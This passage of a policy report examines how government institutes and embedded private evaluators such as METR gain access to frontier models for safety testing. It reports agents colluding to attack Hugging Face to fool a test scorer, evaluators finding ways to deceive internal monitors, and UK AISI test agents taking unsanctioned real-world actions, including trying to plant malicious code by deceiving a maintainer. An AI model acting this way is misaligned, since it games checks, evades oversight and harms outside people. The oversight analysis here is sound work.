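Anthropic did not explain the decision. Some British officials suspected it had acted at the US administration's request, but Minval Politika notes that nobody had confirmed this. In a letter published that month, UK AISI wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organization outside the United States had access to the model. That suggests Anthropic had restricted access to American users generally rather than singling out the institute. Anthropic also said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access in the United States and abroad, so the government probably had at least some influence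 over who could use the model.

It became public on September 24 that the White House had asked for new models to be kept from UK AISI until a US review. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Business Standard reported that a British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg. The evidence for this request is therefore much stronger than for any earlier request about Mythos 5.1.

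The White House said it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. A model that can find software flaws could help an attacker who stole it, so each extra organization with early access adds some risk. But UK AISI had already handled unreleased models from both companies, and its testers might have found dangerous flaws that the American reviewers missed. This reason was also weaker for the three models in Politico's story, because they had been released to the public two days earlier. By then, a delay protected only what ordinary customers could not get, such as versions without safeguards.

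British officials played down the effect. The government said the institute was still working closely with the US government and both companies, and said of AI's risks that "no country can tackle them alone". Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

### What Britain got back

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the Trump administration had restored UK AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relays the story and attributes the reversal to private lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Butcher also writes that a White House order led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. The timing makes that possible, but earlier reports describe a request rather than an order and don't establish why Anthropic withheld it.

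Narayan announced the next day that UK AISI was evaluating the latest models. He was confident that it would be able to test the latest generation, but he came close to acknowledging that the access could end again. The Indian Express reported his warning that a country that relies on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The length of the interruption depends on which dates are used. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts it at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The request must have come before the first report, and for Mythos 5.1 the gap between its release and the reported reversal was 40 days. In October, with access restored, UK AISI could still study the models whose pre-release tests it had missed, but it could no longer find flaws before their release.

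The Straits Times reported that the British government promised the institute extra money later that month, but the money would not oblige anyone to supply the institute with models.

### The European Commission's legal power

The European Commission can demand access under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Levi and colleagues contrast this binding regime and its significant penalties with the "comparatively light-touch" American approach.

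Article 92 of the Act allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model to check whether the developer is complying with the law, if the documents it has received are not enough, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. A warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt the second kind of evaluation. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, and can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

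If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. CAISI and UK AISI have none of these powers.

The Commission still does not have standing access, because it must give a legal basis and reasons for each request and cannot examine every new version at will. The Act also generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the EU market. The voluntary agreements are therefore most useful before release, when the Commission's power is weaker. If a company offered a model only to vetted American organizations, as Anthropic first did with Mythos 5.1, the Commission might have no right to examine it.

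| Arrangement | Basis | When testers get access | Who can refuse or end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Voluntary agreements | Before and after release | The developer or the US government |
| Framework under Order 14409 | Executive order, with voluntary participation | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | The developer, by staying out, or the president, by revoking the order |
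| UK AISI's agreements | Voluntary agreements | Before release, and afterwards in some collaborations | The developer, sometimes at the US government's request |
| European Commission | AI Act | When the Commission opens an evaluation, mainly after release | The Commission, subject to review by the EU's courts |

A legal right could also conflict with American policy. If Washington barred a company from sharing a model with foreigners while the Commission demanded access to it, the company would have to break one side's rules or withdraw the model from Europe. When America's June export controls took effect, the Commission complained that measures should not discriminate against partners and said that security was a shared problem, according to Minval Politika.

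### Proposals for a law in the United States

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further towards compulsory testing than any other bill. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in an evaluation program at the Department of Energy and to supply information on request. A company that deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The program would be in a different department from CAISI.

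Two other proposals, the draft Great American AI Act and the AI Security and Innovation Act, focus on CAISI's capacity. Both would increase its funding, but more money would not by itself create a right of access. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have also proposed a federal framework. Lehane called it a productive step but warned that no draft with a realistic chance of passing would be perfect.

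OpenAI wants the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems, with CAISI providing the lasting expertise. Lehane argues that states lack the resources and the access to classified systems needed for this testing, and that differing state laws would take developers' time away from safety. The argument about expertise is strong for tests that involve weapons or state-backed hacking. OpenAI would also benefit commercially from one set of rules. Its proposal would require companies to undergo audits, report incidents, meet security standards and protect whistleblowers, but it does not explicitly require them to give CAISI a model.

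State laws will not give government testers a right of access soon. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires independent verification of some disclosures. These laws produce more information about a model, but a government tester would still need the developer's permission to attack the model's safeguards.

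An executive order is a weak substitute for a statute, because the next president can revoke it. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office. The institute that grew out of it survived with a new name and remit. Order 14409 also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. If an agency kept a model longer than 30 days, the developer could not rely on the order to get it back.

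### Proposals for a law in the United Kingdom

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he wanted to make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding. Two years later, UK AISI still had no power to compel access, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that only legislation could change this.

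The government's most recent plans include Narayan's planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten the rules for reporting AI-related breaches, according to Butcher. The amendments would apply to companies that operate critical national infrastructure, such as power networks, and would not require an AI developer to let UK AISI test a model. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has also promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common international safety standards. Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", so an agreement that included access for foreign testers looks unlikely for now.

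Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI should depend less on early access. It could help set testing requirements for AI in critical infrastructure, and a national accreditation body could certify the firms that meet them. The institute could also keep developing Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes already use. This work would be useful even if developers stopped sending the institute unreleased models, but it would do little to replace the safeguard testing of 2025, which depended on prototypes and internal documents that only the developers could provide.

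### Would a law have kept access open?

A British law might not have prevented the interruption of September 2026. Parliament can set conditions for selling AI services in the United Kingdom, but it cannot stop the US government from restricting exports. An American company facing a real export ban would almost certainly obey its own government. Britain could then fine the company or block its models, but blocking them would mainly hurt British users and still leave UK AISI with nothing to test.

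But the September intervention seems to have been only a request, so a law could have made a difference. A company with no legal duty to UK AISI has little reason to refuse the White House, especially when the same administration had taken models off the market three months earlier. A company facing a large British fine could have said it was not free to agree. The White House would then have had to drop the request or impose a formal restriction, which it would have had to justify more openly to an ally.

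Requiring access by law might also make the access worse. Lawmakers would struggle to write the close cooperation of 2025 into a statute, and a company under a legal order might offer only what its lawyers thought the law required. This is a reason to keep the legal duty modest. A statute could guarantee notice of each important new version, a basic level of access before and after release, and protection for the developer's secrets. The institutes and the companies could continue to negotiate any deeper access.

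In the United States, a statute could also settle which agency developers deal with. A company may now give a model to CAISI under one agreement and to the NSA under the executive order, for overlapping tests. If Congress named CAISI as the point of entry and required it to share access with the NSA for classified work, a developer could build one interface for both, and a new president could not change the arrangement alone.

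## Could private evaluators inside the companies do this work?

Private evaluators could do part of this work. By autumn 2026, METR had broader access to Anthropic's internal systems than CAISI or UK AISI has publicly reported having. But the evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 mainly checked whether those companies could control their own models, whereas the two government institutes in 2025 looked for ways that people could misuse or hijack models. Private evaluators also lack access to classified information and need the company's consent.

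### What an insider can check

A tester who sends prompts through an interface learns how a model behaves in the tester's own environment. An embedded evaluator can also examine the systems in which the company uses the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by Charnock and colleagues in September 2026, recommends starting with three areas: how the company monitors its AI agents, what limits it puts on them, and whether its models are aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their developers intended.

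AI companies use agents internally to write code, run experiments and grade other models, sometimes with fewer restrictions than customers' agents face. Monitors, many of them AI models, search this activity for signs of harm. An evaluator with access to the live system can measure how much of the activity the monitors cover and how often they miss harmful activity. The evaluator can also check whether a person reviews an alarm in time. This matters because a monitor that reads records after the fact can't stop the action it flags. Anthropic has acknowledged that it had not extensively tested the human-review stage of its monitoring.

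Companies limit agents partly by running them in isolated environments and restricting the passwords and computing power they can obtain. A company's engineers may have applied a sound isolation policy inconsistently, and an evaluator can check for this by trying to break out of the environment. Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment that had tested these controls.

Training records can explain behavior that the finished model does not reveal. For example, Anthropic reported that a configuration error had made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8 percent of training episodes. Such rewards could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good rather than reasoning that shows what it is doing. An outside tester who later read the reasoning and found nothing suspicious would not know about the error unless the company disclosed it.

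Evaluators working inside a company can compare its records with what staff tell them. Engineers often know about workarounds and weak points that nobody has written down, and evaluators on site can ask follow-up questions the same day.

Charnock and colleagues concede that remote evaluators could in theory get the same access as employees. They prefer on-site work partly because it lets the company keep its secrets on its own machines. A company could instead build a copy of its systems for remote testers, but the real systems change so often that the copy might soon be out of date.

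### The first visits

METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic in March 2026 covered only a subset of the company's monitoring and security systems. Its one evaluator found gaps in the monitors' coverage and ways to deceive them. METR's account mentions no test of how staff handled alarms. The exercise was a single engagement, with a follow-up only tentatively planned.

The next public case was an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra came from METR, and Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and analyzed more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

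They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had set up a shared message board during a hacking test. About 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, from July 29 to 31. It invited the investigators back on August 5 and 6 to clear up questions about the data and run more experiments, and again on August 15 and 16 to study a more complete set of records. Until the third visit, the investigators thought a term that recurred in the agents' messages meant a phase of a project. It was actually the name of an agent, usually one that had organized much of the work. If the investigators had had only two days, they could have published that mistake. But the extra days came with extra data, so the case does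 not show how much time alone would have helped.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between June 26 and July 13. The investigators did not examine earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's planned fixes. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators also could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and about 10 percent of the agents' activity was missing from the records. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

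Another exercise at OpenAI overlapped with this investigation but became public only in October. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the company's internal monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They could consult internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. They found several new vulnerabilities, including a potential weakness in the limits on OpenAI's coding agents. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The company was also expanding the monitoring system during the test, so some results may have been out of date by the end.

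### How long evaluators should stay

Charnock and colleagues compare three lengths of assessment and, for assessments that are not continuous, four ways to time them.

| Choice | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | Both sides can plan staff and costs | Evaluators may run out of time before they can follow up an unexpected finding |
| Flexible length, until agreed tests are complete | Evaluators can repeat tests that went wrong | Costs are hard to predict, and the two sides may disagree about when to stop |
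| Continuous | Evaluators can follow changes and check repairs | It takes the most staff, and evaluators may become less independent |
| Timing: ad hoc | Visits are easy to arrange | A company may invite evaluators when it expects a good result |
| Timing: periodic | Evaluators can compare results over time | The company can prepare for each visit |
| Timing: after agreed events | Scrutiny comes when the risk has changed | The company has to report the event |
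| Timing: unannounced | Evaluators see normal conditions | It is hard to arrange security checks and equipment at short notice |

They recommend continuous assessment because companies' internal systems change between visits. An evaluator who stays can see whether a fix still works after the next change and can start investigating an incident without waiting for a contract. Where continuous assessment isn't feasible yet, they would accept periodic visits of flexible length with extra visits after serious incidents or major changes.

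They also want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Each report should cover the evidence, its limits, and any recommendations the company has not carried out. The company could remove sensitive details but not findings it merely dislikes, and it would have to publish a plan in response. Without such reports, the evaluators' continuous presence might help the company's engineers, but outsiders might learn very little.

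Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this would burden companies, which would have to vet evaluators, supervise their access and take engineers away from other work. It may burden the evaluators even more, because few organizations have the necessary skills, and their staff might have to give up pre-release tests or research. If five developers each hosted a team of six, they would need 30 evaluators, about as many technical staff as CAISI appears to have. Charnock and colleagues believe the benefits substantially outweigh the burdens, but continuous assessment is too new for anyone to have tested that.

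Computing adds to the cost. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to run models for their investigation of one incident. That equals 4 percent of CAISI's regular annual budget.

### Anthropic gives METR an office

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting an outside review team with "ongoing access". The team would have desks, company laptops and permissions like those of the company's own risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

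Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

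NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. CNA reports that Anthropic can remove much the same categories of information from METR's reports. METR may therefore see some of this material but be unable to publish it.

METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is creating. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, is negotiating work that would include adversarial testing of models.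 These two projects are closer than METR's to what the government institutes did in 2025, but SecureBio and Faculty get less access than METR.

By November 23, METR had not published any report that it attributed to the embedded team. It had published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment and one on automated research. If the team reports quarterly, as Charnock and colleagues recommend, and the first quarter began with the October announcement, its first report would be due in mid-January 2027.

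### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement six technology companies signed in September.

| Organization | What it will examine | Known terms |
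|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027 |
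| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Apollo's assessment is the most clearly defined. It will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that determined testing does not bring out such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A tester with access only to the public model could help test the second claim but would have little evidence on the others.

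Transluce's task matters because a company's alignment tests can miss serious problems. Anthropic's automated tests found no severe misalignment in a model it called Hacker-Opus, although the model readily took part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

The agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

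OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but it would still be assessing a company that might buy it. Goodfire's project looks more like research help for OpenAI than an independent check.

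### Private evaluators and government institutes compared

| | Private evaluators inside companies | CAISI and UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Classified expertise | None by default | Available through intelligence and security agencies |
| Legal authority | Only what the contract gives them | None to compel access to a model |
| Funding | Donations for METR, and business income for some others | Public budgets |
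| Publication | Depends on each contract | Regular reports from UK AISI; no CAISI model assessments since June 2026 |
| Acting on findings | They can advise the company and, if the contract allows, go public | They can advise the company and alert the rest of the government |

Private evaluators and government institutes have similar legal authority, because both depend on the company's consent. The important difference is that the institutes belong to governments with other powers, such as the export controls the United States used against Anthropic in June. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, ITPro reported.

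In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in private commitments in six months. Spread over three years, that would be nearly $24 million a year, more than twice CAISI's regular budget but far less than UK AISI's. METR refuses payment from AI companies for this work but accepts free access and computing credits, according to its *Featured Research*.

METR's freedom to publish varies by agreement. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an interface in June, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the terms of the engagement, though the investigators could state whether important material was missing. For the monitoring exercise disclosed in October, OpenAI received 61 pages and the public got a broad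 summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

Anthropic's terms are better because the company can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction. But no contract can remove METR's incentive to be careful with criticism. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders to investigate, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. A government institute that depends on voluntary access faces the same pressure.

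### Which tasks need a government?

Private evaluators could probably have done much of the safeguard testing of 2025. FAR.AI's week with GPT-5 suggests that a skilled private team with the same prototypes and helpful-only models as UK AISI could have found many of the same jailbreaks. But OpenAI's November agreements concentrate on the models' own behavior, so OpenAI would need to arrange additional private testing to replace UK AISI's work on biological and cyber misuse.

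Private evaluators may lack the knowledge that classified tests require. A private biologist can judge whether an answer about a pathogen is correct, but may not know whether it contains a detail that weapons experts consider especially dangerous. Private evaluators may also fail to recognize hacking techniques that intelligence agencies know about but the public does not. Those with security clearances could do some of this work, but a government would still have to grant the clearances and supply the information.

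Investigating a company against its wishes also requires legal power. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the Hugging Face attack. They propose a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with organizations such as METR. Fortune (2026) also calls for a regulator, after Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network compared OpenAI's limits on the inquiry to an aircraft manufacturer restricting a crash investigation.

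Under this proposal, the government would secure the evidence, and METR would supply people who already know how to analyze it. The proposal would also address a weakness of the current arrangements, in which Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. A law could let a public body choose the evaluators or approve a list of them, even if companies paid for the work.

Day-to-day checks of a company's monitors and training runs probably don't require a government team. Employees might even speak more freely to private evaluators than to officials whose colleagues could sue the company. But private evaluators need someone to report to if they find a serious danger and the company does nothing. Charnock and colleagues would have them go first to the board or another oversight body, and then to a government agency. In the United States, it is unclear which agency that would be. CAISI can't order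 a company to act, and the NSA's role under Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities.

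## What are the risks of permanent access?

Permanent access can bring government testers too close to the companies they test, expose developers' secrets for longer, and mislead the public into thinking that somebody has found a model safe. Testing itself can also cause harm. In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at UK AISI took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Regulators in other industries have managed some of these risks for decades, but they have legal powers that CAISI and UK AISI lack.

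### Testers who get too close

UK AISI's testers met OpenAI's staff about once a week in 2025, reported flaws in the safeguards and then judged the repaired versions. People who work together this closely may start to trust each other too readily. Testers may also be slow to find fault with a repair they helped design.

Nuclear regulators have faced the problem of closeness between inspectors and plant operators since the 1970s. The US Atomic Energy Commission began stationing inspectors at power plants in 1974, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), expanded the program after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and had resident inspectors at every operating plant by 1981. According to a 1997 NRC staff paper, the program was meant to improve the agency's knowledge of plant conditions,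 its ability to verify operators' performance independently, and its response to incidents. Supporters of standing access to AI models hope for much the same benefits.

The paper also describes inspectors' objectivity as a primary concern since the program began. Resident inspectors usually live near the plant, but the agency discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees (NRC, 2022). They must disclose existing relationships with plant staff or contractors and can stay at one plant for no more than seven years. The NRC's manual chapter *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* also requires managers to oversee the work on site.

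Bank supervision works similarly. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) keeps examiners permanently at US banks with more than $500 billion in assets, according to Charnock and colleagues. Critics worry about regulatory capture, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, defines as a regulator acting in the industry's interest rather than the public's. GAO reported in 2019 that some analysts considered capture a potential cause of the 2007–2009 financial crisis, although weak supervision was only one of many factors. The OCC's new head dropped a plan to move examiners out of the large banks' offices in December 2017, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*.

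It is hard to tell how often closeness changes an examiner's judgment. GAO's reviews focused on agencies' policies and staff conflicts of interest. Such reviews can reveal a risk of capture, but they don't measure how many problems friendly examiners overlooked.

Rotating supervisors is a common remedy for regulatory capture. Under OCC and Federal Reserve policies, the managers who supervise large banks rotate every five years. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had no such requirement when GAO examined it in 2024, and GAO repeated its call for one in June 2026, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*.

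Rotating testers among developers need not take much of an AI institute's staff time. If 15 testers each move to a different developer every five years, three move in an average year. If each works at half speed for the first 13 weeks after moving, the institute loses about 20 tester-weeks a year, less than 3 percent of the 690 available. A small institute would have more trouble finding someone with the right skills for each move.

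Under a cooling-off rule in bank supervision, certain senior examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. A similar rule for AI testers would reduce their incentive to please a future employer, but it could make recruitment harder. Charnock and colleagues think a blanket ban on people with ties to AI companies would be impractical because so few people have the expertise. They favor disclosing and managing conflicts, and having colleagues who do not work inside the company review the findings.

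These remedies don't give AI testers the authority of a federal meat inspector. In the United States, companies cannot slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present, so an inspector who annoys the company keeps access to the plant. CAISI and UK AISI can lose access if a developer dislikes their work. Their testers could therefore become close to a company without having any power over it.

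One-off testers have this weakness too, because they need the developer to invite them back. There is little sign that UK AISI has become lenient. It had worked with OpenAI for about a year when its testers broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours. A sensible precaution would be to let the testers who find a flaw help fix it, but have a second team decide whether the fix worked. That team could come from the other institute if the two governments allowed it.

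### The White House and CAISI

An institute can also lose its independence to its own government. Two former officials described a request for CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

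Critics fear that officials could politicize decisions on cybersecurity and biological weapons, and could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, said the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that required executive discretion and secrecy. He argued that this approach overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

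The article gives no example of an altered finding, but the centre has faced political pressure before. In 2025, Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* cited a Wired report that staff had been told to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" in the systems they evaluated. That autumn, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used CAISI's assessment of the Chinese company DeepSeek to announce that "American AI dominates". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* includes both his statement and the centre's measurements, so readers could at least compare them.

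Others told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. This argument has some merit, because CAISI has had little influence from further away. Transformer reported that CAISI was only peripherally involved when the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed, then approved, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CAISI's evaluations of Anthropic's technology had little apparent effect on the export decision.

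UK AISI still publishes, although its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI and the institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office. A reporting line to political leaders therefore does not necessarily stop a testing body from publishing. It matters more whether those leaders have the power to block publication or change results beforehand.

A formal reporting line would be better than an informal one, because Congress and the public would know who was giving instructions. CAISI could brief the White House on its findings while its technical staff kept the final say over methods and results. It could also send Congress the same assessments at the same time, making it harder for officials to withhold an inconvenient one.

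### One agency as author and judge

The Federation of American Scientists objects to the NSA director both setting and applying the threshold for covered frontier models. A dangerous model could escape review if the threshold is too high, and developers could be asked to hold back harmless models if it is too low. Outsiders could not easily detect either error because the threshold is classified.

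Using one agency has practical advantages. The people who design a secret test understand it best, and they can revise it quickly when models improve. Involving another organization takes time and exposes the test to more people.

The Federation thinks this risk is manageable because the research centers it proposes as outside assessors already work under Defense Department contracts. The department would appoint the assessors, and the division of roles would follow FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services.

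The NSA would get a second opinion, but it would not be fully independent of the government, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department and the suggested centers already work with the agencies involved. An assessor could be more independent if Congress or another department appointed it and received its reports.

### When CAISI stopped publishing

In early June 2026, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop issuing public assessments while the government implemented the June 2 executive order, according to people familiar with the matter cited by the Wall Street Journal. The Journal reported this within about a week of the order, in an article that Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI was still evaluating models internally.

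Implementing the order may not have been the only reason for the halt. Some officials saw it as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over model evaluation, and thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In May, White House officials had also told CAISI to remove its announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while they completed the order. This explains why the page disappeared, which Reuters was unable to establish in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

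The stated reason for the halt in publishing has become less convincing with time. The administration finished its testing framework by early August, and members of Congress began asking that month why the centre had stopped publishing its research, but in November the Associated Press still described publication as stopped. Despite the halt, Scale AI published the DualChem benchmark, which is connected with CAISI, in the autumn.

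The public can still benefit from closed testing. Users of ChatGPT Agent were safer once OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found, whether or not those users heard about the flaws. Officials could also use secret results to warn power companies or hospitals about a new kind of attack.

If the government doesn't publish its test results, people outside it can't compare models or check official claims. CAISI's published DeepSeek assessment compared three Chinese and four American models on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. A business choosing a model could use that information. Publication also pressures companies with weak safeguards to improve them, much as the government's published crash tests pressure carmakers to build safer cars.

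The best argument for secrecy is that some findings would help attackers. This justifies withholding a working jailbreak or delaying a report until the developer has fixed the flaw, but not withholding every assessment. The institutes' 2024 reports gave success rates and described their methods without providing instructions for an attack.

Five senators asked for a similar compromise in an August 3 letter about the administration's limits on access to advanced models. They wanted an unclassified explanation, "with a classified annex if necessary", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. CAISI could publish its assessments in the same form.

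### Leaks and stolen accounts

Every person with access to an unreleased model or its safeguards could leak something or lose a password. In banking, for example, American Banker reported in 2017 that a former Goldman Sachs employee had admitted to illegally obtaining confidential documents from a friend at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

Longer access increases the risk that attackers will compromise an account, even if the testers are careful. Suppose each of 30 independent accounts has a 1 percent chance per year of being compromised. The chance that attackers compromise at least one is about 2.5 percent in a month and 26 percent in a year. Making accounts expire every 90 days limits how long a stolen password works, but doesn't prevent the theft.

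What an attacker could gain would depend on the account's level of access. An account limited to sending prompts may expose an unreleased or helpful-only model, but deeper access could help an attacker copy the model's files or remove its safeguards. To limit the risk, the institute could run routine tests remotely and test only the most sensitive systems on site, where secrets stay on the developer's own machines.

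### Early access as a weapon

A model that finds software flaws for a safety test can also find them for a government hacker. The NSA both gathers foreign intelligence and protects government systems, so its role under the executive order creates an obvious temptation to use the models for hacking. In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump also told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

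There appears to be no public evidence that an agency has used test access for its own cyber operations. Agencies can buy AI services openly, so they may not need to misuse a safety agreement. But a helpful-only version of a model could be especially attractive to them, and foreign customers might distrust a developer they suspected of supplying one.

A contract could allow access only for evaluation, but the developer would struggle to enforce it. If the institute keeps its test questions private, the developer sees how much the testers use the model but not what they use it for. Tests in classified environments are even harder to check. An inspector general with the right security clearance could compare the institute's records with its approved tests and report any other use to Congress.

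The agreement should also cover real flaws that a model finds in widely used software during a test. An intelligence agency might want to keep such a flaw secret and exploit it, while the software's users would want it fixed. By default, the testers should report the flaw to whoever maintains the software, and any exception should require approval from outside the testing team.

### UK AISI's July 2026 incident

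UK AISI's *Incident Report* provides the strongest evidence that testing can cause harm. In July 2026, the institute ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's limits, directed at real people and organizations.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive the person responsible for approving it, who refused. The institute's investigation found no real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

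| Model | Total runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the table, Mythos 5 appears more likely to act outside the limits, but the figures are not a reliable estimate of how often it does so. The runs were not independent, because most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity and later agents reused material that an earlier one had left behind. The test conditions also differed greatly from ordinary use, because the institute had turned on internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

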